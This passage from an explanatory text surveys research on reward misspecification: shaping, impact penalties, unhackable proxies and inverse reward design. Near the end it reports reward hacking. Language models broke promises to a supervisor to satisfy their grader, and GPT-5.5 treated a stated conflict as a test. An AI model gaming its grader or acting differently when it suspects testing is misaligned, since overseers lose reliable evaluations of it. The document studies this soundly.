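Alcaraz also tested a more flexible version, which keeps every action whose expected violations are within a tolerance δ of the lowest. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. Strict priority picks the first action, while a tolerance of 0.3 picks the second. The tolerance lets an agent accept a small risk instead of staying idle, but the designer again has to choose a number. The agent also applies the tolerance to each decision separately, so small risks can add up. Over ten decisions, a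 tolerance of 0.3 could allow up to three extra expected violations.

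## Why a reward that fixes one failure can still miss what was wanted

Most of the repairs so far added a term to the reward or removed one. Adding a comfort penalty meant that switching off the heating was no longer the best policy, and removing a survival bonus led simulated humanoids to walk. Some general results explain which changes to a reward can alter the best policy, and why fixing one flaw usually leaves others.

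### Additions that leave the best policy alone

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked when a designer can add a term to a reward without changing which policy is best. Extra points can guide an agent while it learns, but they can also give it a new goal. In lecture slides on the paper, which share its title, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The agent earned points for driving towards its goal and lost none for driving away, so it drove in circles around its starting point.

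The safe additions have this form:

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Here γ is the discount factor and Φ (phi) is the *potential*, a number the designer assigns to each state, such as a guess at how promising it is. Adding such a term is called *potential-based shaping*.

Suppose a robot vacuum is two steps from a dirty kitchen, with a hallway in between. Cleaning the kitchen earns 10 points and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 6 in the hallway and 0 everywhere else.

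| Step | Extra reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Dock to hallway | 0.9 × 6 − 0 = +5.4 | +5.4 |
| Hallway to kitchen | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 | −5.4 |
| Total | | **0** |

Returning to the dock also loses 6 points, so a trip to the hallway and back gains nothing either. If the designer gave 5.4 points for entering the hallway and deducted none for leaving it, the robot could pace between the dock and the hallway forever and collect 28.4 points, while going straight to the kitchen would earn only 14.4.

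If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, the extra rewards on every route cancel down to minus the potential of the starting state, so they shift every policy's score by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure any other change will preserve the best policy, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. For example, an emissions price of 1 left the factory on dirty energy only because of that factory's costs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

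An ordinary emissions penalty is not potential-based. The factory can make a unit with dirty energy, sell it, and return to the same stock and demand after losing 3λ points to the penalty. Without discounting, a potential-based term would sum to zero over that loop.

The designer could put the penalty in the right form by including total emissions in the state and setting the potential to −2 for each ton emitted so far. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent would then lose 1.9 points on the day it emitted a ton but get back 0.1 points on every later day. Those later points are also worth 1.9 after discounting, so the penalty would not change the best policy. A penalty meant to change the best policy can't come with a guarantee that it leaves that policy unchanged, so the designer has to check separately that the new best policy isn't inaction.

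Shaping therefore addresses only one of the three causes of inaction. It can help an agent that fails to find a good policy, but if doing nothing scores best before shaping, it will still score best afterwards.

### Charging only for the final effect

*All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) builds on the theory of shaping to penalise side effects. Its *distance-impact penalty* uses a distance between states, and Griffin, Skalse and colleagues prove that the penalty's size depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment.

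A simple way to get this property, ignoring discounting, is to subtract points for every increase in distance from a baseline and return them for every decrease. If a robot moves a chair 2 metres to clean under it and then puts it back, it loses 2 points and regains them. If it breaks a vase, it never regains the points it loses. The intermediate terms cancel as they do in shaping, but the designer doesn't reset the potential to zero at the end, so the final distance still reduces the total reward.

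A penalty for every step that the chair is out of place would instead favour hurried cleaning. In Griffin and colleagues' grid worlds, distance-impact penalties prevented side effects while still letting agents complete their tasks. But a penalty on the final effect ignores any harm that ends before the run does. A robot could block a fire exit all afternoon without penalty if it moved away before the run ended.

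### What happens to the things a reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies rewards that cover only some of what people value. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the reward. All four compete for users' limited attention. In the model, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, and the true value is the sum of the amounts.

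The table uses an invented starting point with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers wanted. After the midpoint, each gain in revenue does more harm than good, and the system ends up worse than it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two of the four goals they put in the reward.

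Diversity and well-being stop at zero in the table. The main theorem covers cases where an omitted good can keep falling. However low a level of true value one picks, continued optimisation will eventually push the true value below it, if the omitted good can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that:

- people always prefer more of each good, and the reward always rises with the goods it includes
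- the goods share resources, so that raising one indefinitely means lowering another indefinitely, and past some point the trade is no longer worthwhile
- the reward never changes, and the agent keeps optimising it

The last assumption is the easiest to avoid, since an agent that stopped halfway down the table would have done only good. The second is often realistic because diminishing returns tend to produce it, but this mechanism doesn't harm an omitted good that doesn't compete with anything in the reward.

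The theorem helps explain why rewards keep needing repairs. A new term protects one more good, but the agent can still trade away anything the reward omits. The car-charging reward covered emissions and drivers' needs but not transformer overloads, and the pricing agents' reward counted profits but not customers' losses.

### Remedies, and one case for switching off

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that some remedies work in their model. In one, the agent keeps every omitted good at its present level, so any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain. General impact penalties aim at roughly this, but it is hard to make an agent leave many things unchanged when nobody has listed them.

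Alternatively, the designer can revise the reward while the agent works. This guarantees nothing against the worst possible agent, which might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The designer's best option is then to choose inaction by switching the agent off immediately, for a gain of exactly zero.

Revising the reward does work if the agent is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up an omitted good only to get more of a rewarded one. The designer should reward the goods that currently add the most value per unit of resources, and review the choice before the agent has changed much. At the start of the table, a unit of resources adds seven times as much value when spent on revenue as on diversity, so the designer should reward revenue. At the midpoint, all four goods add the same value per unit of resources, and the designer should stop the agent there.

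Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the designer always rewards the goods with the highest and lowest marginal value, and the agent holds the rest constant, the process converges on the best attainable state.

All of this requires a designer who can tell at each review how much every good is worth, including community well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. It also requires that the agent not interfere with the reviews.

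### Rewards that are incomplete but never misleading

A designer might accept an incomplete reward as long as a higher score never means a worse result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a reward an *unhackable* proxy for the true goal. The proxy may treat two policies as equal when one is better, but it must never rank the worse one higher.

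They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers give the points for each room in that order.

| True value | Proxy | Does the proxy mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: it prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: it prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

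The proxy could safely leave out one room but not two. Roughly, a designer can ignore some details if together they matter less than any single detail the proxy includes.

Even the harmless proxies fail once the robot can act at random. In the first row, suppose the robot cleans only the attic, and only half the time. It averages 0.5 points on both the proxy and the true goal. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true goal, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true goal does or give them all the same score. This still holds when considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

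A reward for a narrow task will therefore conflict with people's broader values somewhere, but the conflict may involve only policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would give too little credit for doing so. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings.

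*Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from the view that rewards for complex tasks are nearly always misspecified, and proposes an easier test for whether a reward is hackable. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the test, a proxy reward is hackable if it correlates with the true goal under some reference policy, but the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true goal than the reference policy. Whether a reward counts as hackable therefore depends on the reference policy.

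### What zero should mean

Most of the rewards so far have used doing nothing as the reference and given it a score of zero. Where zero is set often doesn't affect which policy scores highest. If every run lasts 20 steps, adding 5 points to each step adds 100 to every policy's score and leaves their ranking unchanged. But if a run can end early, the same addition rewards the agent for prolonging it, as the survival bonus did for the humanoid.

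The score's zero point matters more when people use the score to decide whether a system is worth having. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* compares a system with its *baseline value*, the total reward people could expect if nobody deployed it. This resembles the score for a system that does nothing but can be quite different, because without the system people carry on with their own work.

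The paper's example is a grid with one good square and one bad one, where the reward depends on the distance to each. People have already brought the world close to the good square, and without the agent they would keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from the improvements still to come. Deploying the agent replaces people's moves with its own, so an agent that always stays put would score only 4.1, which is worse than having no agent.

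To say how much worse, the paper adds a second reference point, the *orthogonal value*. This is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world in the game Minecraft where random blocks replace the city that players have built. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η (eta) if:

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

The idle agent's value of 4.1 is almost halfway down to the grid's orthogonal value of 0, which makes it catastrophic to degree 0.47. In a world as rich as Minecraft, the degree would be close to 0 for a broken vase and close to 1 for losing the city. The definition is a tool for theorists and doesn't give designers a reward to train on, because calculating the baseline value requires already knowing the true reward.

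### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer who can't write down the true reward can have the agent treat the written one as a clue. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind. The probability of writing a particular reward, given the true one, is then proportional to:

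exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent works backwards from this formula to the true rewards that the designer might have meant.

In the paper's example, a designer trains a robot on dirt and grass, with a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. If the robot later meets lava and follows the reward as written, it may drive straight in, because the reward gives no useful score for lava. With *inverse reward design*, the robot can infer that any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the designer may well have intended a very low one. It then plans for the worst of the likely rewards and goes around the lava.

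Planning for the worst case makes the position of zero important again. Suppose two true rewards are equally likely.

| | Go | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 3 | 0 |
| Reward B | 2 | 4 |
| Worst case | **2** | 0 |

The robot goes. If the designer measures rewards relative to staying, going is worth 3 under A and −2 under B, and staying is worth 0 under both. The worst case for going is now −2, so the robot stays. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot of this kind picks the option fixed at zero unless the alternative is better under every likely reward. They consider it an advantage that a very uncertain robot stays where it is. But in their tests, measuring rewards relative to the robot's usual behaviour in training worked better than fixing the starting state at zero.

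The method reliably avoided lava in simple tests. It did worse when the robot identified terrain using a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. It also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, because it can't tell them from bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key.

### Moving the problem to the judge

*Reward learning* can replace the written reward with one from a model trained on people's comparisons of examples of behaviour. Nobody has to list what matters or choose the weights, and people can often recognise a bad result that they would not have thought to penalise.

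An agent trained on a judge's approval maximises that approval, which is another proxy. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which the learned reward wrongly scored as a success. They argue that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should use them only to train a policy in a safe setting, then validate the policy before release.

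In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models learn to aim at satisfying the *grader*, the program that scores their work. They took two versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and trained copies of each on one of two sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second set reverses these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

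| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | **87%** | **9%** |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict. The trend was similar on average across 14 coding tests in which the documents disagreed about harmless matters, such as which quotation marks to use. Results changed much less during training when the conflict was between users and leadership, with no grader involved. Deliberately training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a stronger effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

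These results come mainly from coding tasks and from models without the safety training a released model would receive. They show that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to please its grader, but not how common this is in the models people use.

Højmark and colleagues explain why it may be hard to train a model out of aiming for whatever the grader rewards. The usual way to fix a bad proxy is to train on cases where the proxy and the true goal disagree. But the grader also assigns the reward in each new case, so a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one that pursues the developers' goal. A new penalty may only teach the model what the grader now checks.

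Validation before release has the same weakness, because a model that aims to please its judge will also try to please its testers. When the researchers described the grader's preference in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the users. This is one reason they changed the models' beliefs through training instead.
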